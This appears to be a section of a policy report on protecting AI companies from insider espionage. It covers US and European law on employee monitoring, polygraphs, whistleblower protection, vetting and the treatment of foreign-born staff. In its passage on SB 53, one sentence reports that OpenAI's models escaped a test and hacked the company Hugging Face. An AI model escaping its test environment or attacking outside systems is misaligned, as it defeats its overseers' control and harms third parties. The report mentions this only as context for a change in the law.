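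Old records matter because a foreign intelligence service may spend a year or more cultivating one person. Many systems delete their logs after a few weeks or months, partly to save money and partly because privacy law discourages keeping personal data without a reason. A company should decide early which logs it would need to investigate an approach made two years before, and write down why it keeps them.

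Companies with classified contracts must run insider-threat programmes under federal rules, but other AI companies have no equivalent rulebook. *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, recommends that the government publish one for companies outside the classified system.

### Questions and physical searches

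Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including refusing to answer questions about missing files. The Fifth Amendment's right to silence doesn't restrict a private employer acting on its own, and prosecutors can generally use what an employee tells the company. Government agencies have less freedom with their own staff. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors can't use statements that a public employee made under threat of dismissal.

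A threat of dismissal doesn't work on someone who has already resigned. It can also backfire with some people on work visas, who typically have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. They may give a false answer to keep the job, or leave the country before the FBI has opened a case.

The interviewer can tell an employee that they will be fired if they leave the room, but can't lock the door, which would be false imprisonment. Unionised employees can also insist on having a union representative at an interview that might lead to discipline, a right the Supreme Court established in *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975). This right doesn't currently extend to workplaces without a union, which include most leading AI companies.

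An employer can search its own desks, lockers, laptops and phones unless it has promised staff that these are private. It can also make bag checks a condition of entering or leaving the building. Apple did this at its California shops, and in *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020) the state's supreme court held that the company had to pay hourly staff for the time they spent waiting to be checked.

### Company email, chat and phone calls

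Two federal laws cover monitoring on company systems. The Wiretap Act covers messages and calls in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers messages a service holds. An organisation that breaks the Wiretap Act can be fined up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The U.S. Code lets a communications provider's staff intercept messages on its own facilities when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's "rights or property". A company that runs its own mail server can use this exception to scan outgoing messages for code or model weights. Consent is a broader basis, since under federal law, once an employee accepts a monitoring policy, the company may also monitor messages that outsiders send to that employee.

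Employees consent only to the monitoring described in the policy they accepted. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employer had told its sales staff that it would listen to their sales calls. A supervisor listened to a personal call in which an employee discussed a job interview elsewhere. The federal appeals court held that the company could listen only long enough to learn that the call was personal. An AI company that records its customer-support lines therefore can't use the recordings to learn which engineers are talking to recruiters.

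For stored messages, the law exempts access that the service provider authorises and users' access to their own messages, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurance company suspected an agent of passing secrets to competitors and searched his email on its own server. The appeals court found no violation because the company was the provider. A company that rents its email from Google or Microsoft has a weaker claim to be the provider and should rely on its policy and the administrator rights in its contract. As of July 2026, Congress had not amended this part of the law since 2018, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site.

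### Personal accounts on work machines

Owning a laptop or phone doesn't give a company the right to open every account the device can reach. In 2013 a federal court in Ohio considered the case of a Verizon employee who returned her work phone while it was still logged in to her personal Gmail. Foley & Lardner's *Resist the Urge to Access*, a law firm's guide for employers, reports that her former supervisor allegedly used the phone to read more than 48,000 of her emails. Verizon and the supervisor argued that the law applied only to hackers and that she had authorised the reading. The court rejected both arguments, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

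Verizon also argued that it counted as the provider because it had supplied the phone. According to Foley & Lardner, courts generally look at who runs the server that holds the email, which in this case was Google.

eDiscovery Law's *Stored Communications Act Does Not Apply to Unauthorized Access to Previously Opened* reports that the employee lost part of her case because she could not sue over emails she had already opened and left in her account. That ruling may not help California companies, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that the law can protect opened emails too.

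Later employers made similar mistakes. In 2017, a Maryland court let a former marketing representative sue her employer for allegedly accessing her Gmail messages through the phone she had returned, according to Mintz's *Employer’s Accessing of Employee’s Personal Email Account from Company Mobile Phone* (2017). In a Kansas case described by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, someone used an administrative assistant's work computer to log in to her personal email and social media. The company fired her soon afterwards, citing her conversations about a new job. In August 2022, a judge refused to throw out her claim, and the company then settled.

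An investigator who finds a suspect's Gmail open on a company laptop should record that the tab is there, disconnect the machine from the internet and call a lawyer. The investigator can usually examine company files on the disk and any record there that someone attached them to a personal message. But clicking through the inbox fetches messages from Google's server, which has caused legal trouble for other employers.

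The boundary is less clear when staff use one phone for both work and personal life. Amar Bhakta, an Apple employee, sued the company in 2024 over its access to employees' devices and iCloud accounts. According to Fortune (2024), he alleges that Apple can use a personal iCloud account on a work device to reach data on other devices linked to the account, perhaps including family members' devices. An AI company can avoid this problem by giving sensitive staff a separate work phone and forbidding personal accounts on it.

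### Recordings and social media in California

A California company can record an interview if it announces the recording and the employee agrees to continue. The state's all-party consent rule bars it from recording secretly, even if it runs the investigation from another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia recorded phone calls with clients in California. Georgia law allowed this, but the California Supreme Court applied California's rule.

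A company can read employees' public posts, as anyone can. But section 980 of California's Labor Code bans employers from asking staff for their social media passwords or telling them to log in while a manager watches. The law's definition of social media includes personal emails and text messages. An employer can still ask an employee to share content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, but it may use that content only for the investigation or a related proceeding.

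The company could therefore ask the engineer for his messages with the consultant if it had reason to suspect misconduct. It couldn't ask for his password and read them itself, or make every engineer hand over a year of private messages as a precaution.

### California's privacy law and new limits on AI monitoring

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023. Covered employers must tell staff what personal data they collect and why, and must collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Staff can ask to see their data, so an employee who suspects an investigation might use a request to learn about it. The company can withhold legally privileged material. The law also exempts businesses from duties that would stop them from complying with other laws, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)*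 notes.

Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require companies to assess the risks of certain automated processing. This includes using software that infers an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, as insider-risk systems generally do. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess the systems they already use.

California then passed three more workplace laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The most important for counterintelligence is *SB 947* (2026), cited here from the final text on GovBuddy, a bill tracker. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, and the company must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. The employee can then ask for a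 description of the data the system used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state had banned sole reliance. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

This would affect AI monitoring like the monitoring Anthropic plans for its development logs. The law exempts firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage logins, but not software that gives an employee a risk score. The company can still use the score to open a case, but it should then base its decision on the evidence investigators find. It ought to do that anyway, because an unusual pattern of downloads rarely proves much.

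GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bans the use of AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. Some insider-risk software looks for anger or resentment in messages because foreign intelligence services look for the same things. From January 2027, that feature will be hard to use in California. The law allows tools that "ensure safety" but doesn't define safety, so a company would be taking a risk by assuming the word covers the security of its model weights. Searching messages for a file name or a suspicious web address would remain legal.

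The third law bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. A badge reader may still record someone going in and out, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), and staff can carry a required badge inside if it has no camera, microphone or AI. All three laws have exemptions for defence work under federal contracts, but only for the operations the contract covers, so a Pentagon contract for one product wouldn't exempt the whole company.

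### The polygraph

An AI company cannot screen staff with polygraphs as intelligence agencies do. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test. The ban includes voice-stress analysers and similar devices, so it probably also covers software that claims to detect lying from someone's voice or face.

An employer investigating an economic loss can request a polygraph test, but no other lie-detector test, and must meet several conditions under federal rules (online Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026).

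| Condition | An example that meets it | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation concerns a specific incident | Someone copied training code to a personal drive on 3 March | The company wants to know whether anyone is stealing |
| The business has suffered a loss | An employee took a trade secret | A suspected intelligence officer has befriended an engineer who has handed over nothing |
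| The employee had access to the property | The employee could open the code repository | The employee had no means of reaching the code or helping someone else take it |
| The company reasonably suspects this employee | The employee opened the files at an unusual hour and gave an account that badge records contradict | The employee is one of 40 people with access |
| The employee gets a detailed written statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays | It describes the loss, the employee's access and the reasons for suspicion, and someone who can legally bind the company signs it | It mentions only a theft and the employee's access |

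A threatened loss doesn't count, so a company can't use the test while a foreign service is still cultivating someone. Even after a theft, the company must tell a possible spy in a written statement, two days before the test, what it has noticed and why it suspects him. It may leave out the name of a colleague who reported him, but little else of importance.

The employee can refuse the polygraph test or stop it at any point. According to the statute as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2022), a compliance publisher, the company can't dismiss someone solely because of the polygraph chart or a refusal. It needs additional evidence, though the evidence that justified requesting the test can be enough. The company needs the employee's consent or a court order to send the results to the FBI, but if the employee admits a crime, it may pass on the admission without either.

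Companies lose less from these restrictions on polygraph tests than it may seem. In 2003 the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, estimated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 people, 10 of whom were spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Tests can also miss spies. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while he was spying for Moscow.

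Exemptions let the federal government test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. The Defense Department's exemption covers employees of its contractors in general, while the FBI's covers only people working on the FBI contract. Others apply to contractors of the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and to some consultants with access to top-secret information. These exemptions don't allow contractors to run the tests themselves.

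The FBI can also ask a suspect to take a polygraph during a criminal investigation. The employer can give the suspect time off to attend, but it shouldn't arrange the test, pay for it, or use the result.

State laws may be stricter than the federal ban on lie detector tests. California bars private employers from making a test a condition of employment, and an employer that requests one must first tell the employee about this protection in writing. Massachusetts bans employers from requesting a test at all. Washington State exempts people in "sensitive positions directly involving national security" from its ban, but private employers there must still follow the federal ban.

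### Labour organising and whistleblowing

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. A company may not spy on this activity or make staff believe it is doing so. In February 2025 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, withdrew a 2022 memo proposing tighter limits on electronic monitoring, but this didn't change the law.

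Enforcing security rules can conflict with labour rights. An access record would look the same whether an engineer opened a colleague's calendar to organise a meeting about working conditions or to help a foreign service. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board's prosecutors accused Google of illegally monitoring and dismissing employees who had been organising. Google had said that the employees broke its data-security rules. The board has also accused Apple of monitoring and restricting employees' conversations on Slack, according to Tech.co's *Apple Accused of Staff Surveillance and Censorship in Lawsuit*.

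Whistleblowers may lawfully reveal some of the secrets that a counterintelligence team protects. Federal law grants immunity from trade-secret liability to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Securities rules also prohibit companies from stopping anyone from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A confidentiality agreement can't override either protection.

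California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protections for staff at frontier developers, companies that train AI models with extraordinary amounts of computing power. The law, as published on the legal information site FindLaw, protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

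Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that this might include information security staff, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. An investigator hired to protect the company's secrets may therefore be protected when reporting some of them to the government. Other employees are protected when they report violations of law, including violations of SB 53.

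Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also weakened safeguards critics wanted. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large developer. A lawsuit could cost the company much more. Once an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

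Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a security team used badge records and document logs to identify an anonymous reporter, it would defeat the channel's purpose and give the employee strong evidence in a retaliation case.

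SB 53 may change again. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

### Investigating leakers and critics

SB 53 doesn't protect someone who talks to a journalist or an outside researcher, so a company may investigate such leaks and dismiss people over them. The danger is that a company will start using counterintelligence methods on anyone who embarrasses it. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), a pilot ran a password-protected website that criticised the airline's management. A vice-president logged in under the names of two other pilots, with their permission. The appeals court found no illegal wiretap, because he had read stored pages, but it let the pilot pursue claims under the Stored Communications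 Act and labour law.

eBay's security team did far worse in 2019. Its staff, who included a former police captain, harassed a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter had criticised the company. They sent the couple live cockroaches and a funeral wreath, and travelled to their home to follow them. The head of the team went to prison for nearly five years, and eBay paid a $3 million criminal penalty. Executives had complained angrily about the newsletter, and the security team treated it as a threat.

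Even a lawful leak hunt can damage a counterintelligence programme. Google found out about the woman in the New York gym because an engineer trusted its security team enough to report her. He might have kept quiet if he had seen the same team questioning colleagues about their politics or safety concerns. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Whether or not his claim is true, staff at other companies will notice such cases when they decide whom to trust.

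A company can reduce the risk by having a lawyer outside the security team approve any search for a leaker. The lawyer should ask who received the information, whether the disclosure was legally protected and what evidence, if any, points to a foreign service. Without such evidence, the company should treat the matter as an ordinary employment case, with a narrower search and no access to counterintelligence files.

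### Europe and Britain

Monitoring that is legal in an American company's US offices may be illegal in its London or Zurich offices. Employers in Europe must generally show that monitoring is necessary for a legitimate purpose and that a less intrusive method wouldn't work. An employee's consent is usually a poor legal basis for monitoring, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer.

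Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights illustrate the limits on workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's messages to his fiancée and brother on a work messaging account and dismissed him for personal use. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its judges hadn't properly checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket used hidden cameras near its tills for ten days after large, unexplained losses. The court accepted this because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious theft and limited the filming.

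Germany is stricter about monitoring employees who aren't under suspicion. In 2017 its Federal Labour Court rejected evidence from software that recorded every keystroke on an employee's computer, because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it installed the software. Where a German office has a works council, an elected body that represents staff, the company also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour, so a security team can't secretly switch on a new insider-risk system there. Since February 2025 the European Union has also banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

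Britain's data protection regulator allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. It expects senior approval, a written risk assessment and a short, targeted operation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that needs to process personal data to prevent or investigate crime, or to safeguard national security, no longer has to weigh that purpose against the employee's interests in each case. The company must still show that the processing is necessary. It could therefore copy the laptop of an engineer it suspects of selling code, but not the laptops of his whole team as a precaution.

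## Vetting staff before and after they are hired

Most monitoring begins on an employee's first day. Before then, a company knows only what the candidate has told it and what a background check found. The government learns far more about a person before granting a security clearance, which allows them to see classified information.

A commercial background check on an engineer usually takes a few days. A screening firm confirms degrees and past jobs, and searches court records in the places where the candidate has lived. This catches invented qualifications and criminal convictions, but someone working for a foreign intelligence service may have neither.

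### Background checks and clearance investigations

| Step | Typical commercial check | Clearance investigation | What a company can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A CV and a short form | Ten years of homes and jobs; seven years of foreign travel and close foreign contacts | Much of it, though lying to a private employer usually isn't a crime |
| Criminal records | Court searches by name | Fingerprint search of FBI records, plus local police records | Court searches; most private employers can't search the FBI's files |
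| Finances | Sometimes a credit report | Credit and tax history, foreign assets, and reports that banks file with the Treasury | Questions about foreign income; credit reports where state law allows |
| Intelligence and immigration files | None | Searches of several agencies' records | Nothing |
| Interviews | Referees chosen by the candidate | For top-secret access, the candidate, colleagues, neighbours and often a former spouse | Interviews with the candidate and former colleagues |
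| Decision | A recruiter or manager, often with no written standard | Thirteen published guidelines, written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal | The procedure, but not every criterion |
| After hiring | Usually nothing | Automatic record checks; a duty to report foreign travel and some contacts | Reporting rules; commercial alerts about new court cases, with consent |

The guidelines cover debt, drug use, criminal conduct, outside work and foreign influence, among other things. Officials can approve a candidate who has relatives abroad. They consider how close the relationship is, which country the relative lives in, whether the relative works for its government, and how strong the candidate's ties to the United States are. If they still have doubts, they must decide in favour of national security.

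An AI company could easily write its own vetting guidelines, name the person who decides and let a rejected employee challenge the facts. These steps would make it harder for a manager to base a security decision on a hunch about someone's accent.

Other parts of the clearance process are harder for companies to copy. Clearance investigators ask about some psychological conditions and treatment, but the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities before they make a job offer. California also makes most employers wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal convictions.

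A long questionnaire also creates a security risk, because the answers could be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A list of which researchers have debts or elderly parents in Shanghai would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing whom to approach. A company that asks such questions should store the answers separately from ordinary personnel files and delete what it no longer needs.

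Clearance investigations miss people too. The Justice Department alleged in 2014 that USIS, then the government's largest investigation contractor, had passed off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete. Even a thorough investigation covers only someone's past, and many spies are recruited years after they are hired, so the government has replaced most of its five- and ten-year reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for new entries, and an investigator follows up on anything serious.

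Many AI researchers couldn't get a security clearance, because only US citizens ordinarily qualify and an employer needs a government reason to sponsor them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends vetting designed for access to sensitive AI, but this isn't among the ten priorities ranked highest by the experts consulted for it.

### Consent and notice

Despite its name, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm, including reports with no credit information in them. The employer must follow these steps:

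1. Tell the person, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report, and get written permission.
2. Before rejecting the person because of the report, provide a copy and a summary of their rights. Employers commonly then wait about five working days so that the person can dispute errors.
3. After the decision, send a notice naming the screening firm and explaining how to challenge the report.

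Small mistakes in the disclosure form can be expensive. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an employer had wilfully broken the law by adding a liability waiver to the form. Wilful violations cost $100 to $1,000 per person, even if nobody lost money, and a large company may use the same form for thousands of applicants.

The second step also gives a real spy a chance to learn what the company has found. Federal agencies can delay giving someone a report during a national security investigation, but private employers can't. A separate exemption for suspected misconduct lets a company hire an outside firm to investigate an existing employee without notifying them or getting their permission first. If the company then dismisses the employee, it need only give them a summary, without naming its sources. The exemption covers specific suspicions,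 so it wouldn't justify secretly screening the whole research department.

The federal act doesn't apply when a company's own staff do the research. But California generally requires an employer that collects public records on someone, such as court judgments, to give that person a copy unless they have waived the right to one. The state also lets employers use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, so companies can probably use them for most AI researchers.

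Candidates can refuse to answer questions, but they may not get the job if they do. Anthropic says in its privacy notice for staff and applicants that providing information is voluntary, but that it may be unable to employ someone who withholds personal information it needs.

### Citizenship, national origin and export rules

American law treats citizenship and national origin separately. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders, but not people on work visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, which includes ancestry, and also protects visa holders.

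Both laws have narrow security exceptions. An employer may require citizenship if it has to under a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Under Title VII, it may reject someone who doesn't meet a security requirement imposed by statute or executive order, such as a clearance required for the job. A company's own fear of espionage doesn't satisfy either exception. An employer also can't freely reject visa holders, because courts have read section 1981, which comes from an 1866 civil rights law, as banning private discrimination against non-citizens.

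A government official can openly weigh the fact that a candidate's brother lives in China, but a private company that did the same could face a discrimination claim. The company is on safer ground if it asks every candidate for a sensitive job the same questions about conduct and obligations. It can ask whether a foreign government has paid for their studies or research, whether they owe that government anything in return, and whether they hold a position in another company. An American-born engineer with an undisclosed consulting contract in Dubai should then get more attention than a Chinese-born colleague who phones her mother every week.

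Britain gives employers more discretion. Its Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by nationality but lets people do anything "proportionate" to safeguard national security. A private employer can try to rely on this, though it would have to show a tribunal why a less discriminatory measure wouldn't have worked.

Export rules complicate vetting because they depend on nationality. Under the main American regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Even discussing the technology at a whiteboard can count. The rules use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. Green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons.

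The company therefore has to classify each technology before it can tell who needs a licence. Designs for advanced chips are often controlled, while published research generally isn't. Some of what an AI company wants to keep secret may not be controlled either. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule.

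General Motors combined its export assessment with its check that new employees could legally work in the United States, and it required green-card holders to produce an unexpired foreign passport. Export rules treat green-card holders like citizens, so it didn't need the passports. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty and to separate the two processes. After making a job offer, an employer can ask every new hire whether they belong to a group that needs no export licence, and ask only those who don't for their country of citizenship. It should keep the answers apart from Form I-9, the work-authorisation form, for which employees choose which acceptable documents to show.

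In August 2023, the Justice Department similarly accused SpaceX of wrongly using export rules as a reason to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied it, and the department dropped the case in February 2025. Enforcement varies with the administration, but rejected applicants can bring their own complaints.

### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic wrote in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before its stock-market listing, that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there. The passage, which Constantin quotes, describes actual attempts, whereas many risks listed in such filings are hypothetical. It doesn't reveal how many people tried, whether anyone got a job or who sent them.

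North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. Its IT workers take remote jobs abroad under false names, mainly to earn money for the state, though some have also stolen data. Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work at large American technology companies. It banned the accounts. A coding test that an applicant takes alone at home is now poor evidence of their identity or ability to code.

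An ordinary background check may not catch such a person either. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a North Korean after four video interviews. He passed the background check because he had stolen a real American's identity, and he had used AI to alter the photograph. KnowBe4 found out only when his new laptop began loading malware.

North Korean applicants who pretend to live in the United States often need help from someone there. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers would appear to be in the country. Her scheme involved more than 300 companies, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

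Companies can catch most of these tricks by testing the link between the person and the identity:

- Meet every finalist in person at least once, and check that the same person turns up on the first day.
- Compare an identity document with the applicant's face, live, instead of accepting a scan.
- Call former employers on numbers found independently, not numbers from the CV.
- Hand over the laptop at an office. If that is impossible, treat a late change of delivery address as a warning.
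- Look for remote-control software or hardware on new laptops, and for several employees who share an address, phone number or bank account.

Unscripted questions help too. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken became suspicious of an applicant when he joined a call under a different name from the one on his CV. Its security team kept interviewing him to study his methods, then asked him to show his identity document and recommend restaurants in the city where he claimed to live. He couldn't do so convincingly. Asking such questions only of applicants with Asian names would be discriminatory, and a foreign service could easily get around that rule.

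Applicants can also gather information without getting a job. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) describes a January warning from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. CVs sent to defence contractors accounted for a significant share of the suspicious approaches reported to the agency. A candidate can ask what the team is building, which chips it uses and why the last person left, and an interviewer trying to impress a strong candidate may answer. Ouellette recommends training recruiters to recognise such approaches. AI companies could also write down which projects interviewers may discuss.

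None of these checks catches someone whose identity, degree and reason for wanting the job are all genuine, but who has agreed to help a foreign intelligence service or does so later.

### Strider and other screening firms

Some companies buy outside help to look for such arrangements. Strider, an American firm that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, claims that its products can vet employees in sensitive jobs, rescreen them regularly, and track "risky affiliations, publications, and talent flows". The products can also connect to a company's email security system to find messages from state-backed recruiters. Márquez reports in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* that Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening and that some companies use Strider. If a candidate appears in Strider's system, the employer can look further into the person's family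 and financial ties.

Strider works from public and commercial information, much of it in Chinese. Its best-known study, published in 2022, identified 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and later moved to China for research. Few corporate security teams could do this kind of research themselves. But changing employers isn't spying, and most of the scientists had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers, not permanent staff.

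In its brochure for AI companies, Strider uses the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January, to argue that they need such monitoring. While still at Google, Ding presented himself as the chief executive of his own start-up at an investor conference in Beijing, and a firm that monitored Chinese business news might have noticed this. A background check before Google hired him in 2019 wouldn't have found the start-up, because he didn't found it until 2023.

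The brochure gives no accuracy figures, such as how many recruited employees Strider has identified or how many innocent people it has flagged. Customers rarely publish such results, and they may never learn which cleared employees were spies. A buyer could test the firm by giving it a list of employees whose histories the buyer already knows well and counting the mistakes. The buyer should get the employees' permission first.

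Mistakes would fall on some groups of employees more than others. Suppose a company has 5,000 innocent employees, 500 of whom studied in China, and a system wrongly flags 2% of the staff, or 100 people. If nearly all the flags are due to Chinese affiliations, about one in five of those who studied in China will be under suspicion, while hardly anyone else will be.

False matches are likely for several reasons. Different Chinese names often look identical in the Latin alphabet, so a system can attribute a stranger's military research to a job applicant called Wei Zhang. Some leading Chinese engineering universities have close ties to the defence industry but also teach thousands of students who never work on weapons. Chinese institutions also sometimes list foreign scientists as affiliates after a single lecture. An investigator should ask the person about a match before drawing conclusions.

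Screening firms may also be subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claim that it had sold personal profiles to recruiters without following the act. A disclaimer on Spokeo's website did not protect it. If a firm supplies information about a named candidate for a hiring decision, the employer should assume the candidate has a right to notice and a copy of the information unless its lawyers can explain why not. A service that only identifies suspicious email senders poses much less of a legal problem and may be a more useful purchase.

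### The dispute over foreign-born staff

When the FBI arrested an engineer in October 2026 over a recorder hidden at OpenAI, the government emphasised his nationality. The Department of Justice put it in the headline of *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. But Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, pointed out that prosecutors charged him only with illegal interception and hadn't said what he meant to do with the recordings. Leavy also reported that the engineer was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so his case can't show whether Saudi staff are riskier than others.

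People who want tighter limits on foreign staff argue that some governments can put pressure on their citizens in ways an American employer can't prevent. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who still live in the country. Some statistics support the concern. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people involved in spying and related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, far above their share of the population. But the count includes illegal exports as well as spying, and it reflects whom the authorities chose to investigate.

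Nationality is still a poor guide to whom a company should trust. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi Arabia obtained private information about its critics through two Twitter employees, according to American prosecutors. One was a Saudi citizen, who fled the country before he could be arrested. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. A ban on Saudi staff would have kept out only one of them. A company would also be inconsistent if it excluded a Chinese citizen because her parents live in Beijing but hired a naturalised American whose parents live there too. To be consistent, it would have to discriminate among American citizens by ancestry, which is illegal.

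AI companies would also lose many of their best researchers under a broad ban. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, examined authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. For every 30 Chinese researchers who worked on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China now offers scientists a special visa and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers.

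Pushing people out can also help the country officials are worried about. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, of being a communist and took away his clearance. It held him for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a brilliant researcher doesn't need access to everything. They are right, and this is the best argument for closed project rooms and for rules that stop anyone from copying model weights on their own. But these limits can apply to everyone regardless of nationality, which also protects the company against American-born spies.

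Civil rights groups object for a different reason, which is that earlier campaigns treated innocent people badly. In 2015 federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at gunpoint and accused him of sending the design of a protected device to China. Prosecutors dropped the case after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and researcher, examined economic espionage prosecutions from 1997 to 2015 and found that about a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, compared with about a tenth of those with Western names.

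The Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, began in 2018 and ended in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed. Some lawyers believe it has returned without the name. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who sees sharply rising scrutiny of researchers with links to China. Most of those investigations hadn't led to charges by June. They may end up finding nothing or may just be unfinished, but an employer who hears about one may act before anyone knows which.

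The fears have since spread to technology workers. KQED's November 2026 podcast episode *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears* followed reports that Nvidia's leader, Jensen Huang, had an affair with someone who US officials say had contact with Chinese intelligence. Some Asian Americans in the industry worried that colleagues would suspect people who had nothing to do with it.

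The usual answer to the civil rights objection is that foreign governments do threaten employees' families, and a company can't ignore this. But the employees they threaten are also the ones who most need to trust the security team. If police in Chengdu visit an engineer's father, she can warn the company before anything is stolen, but she is unlikely to do so if she expects to lose her job and, in many cases, her visa. A company could promise in writing that reporting such pressure won't by itself lead to dismissal, offer her a lawyer, and move her temporarily to less sensitive work at the same pay.

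## Noticing that a foreign state is cultivating an employee

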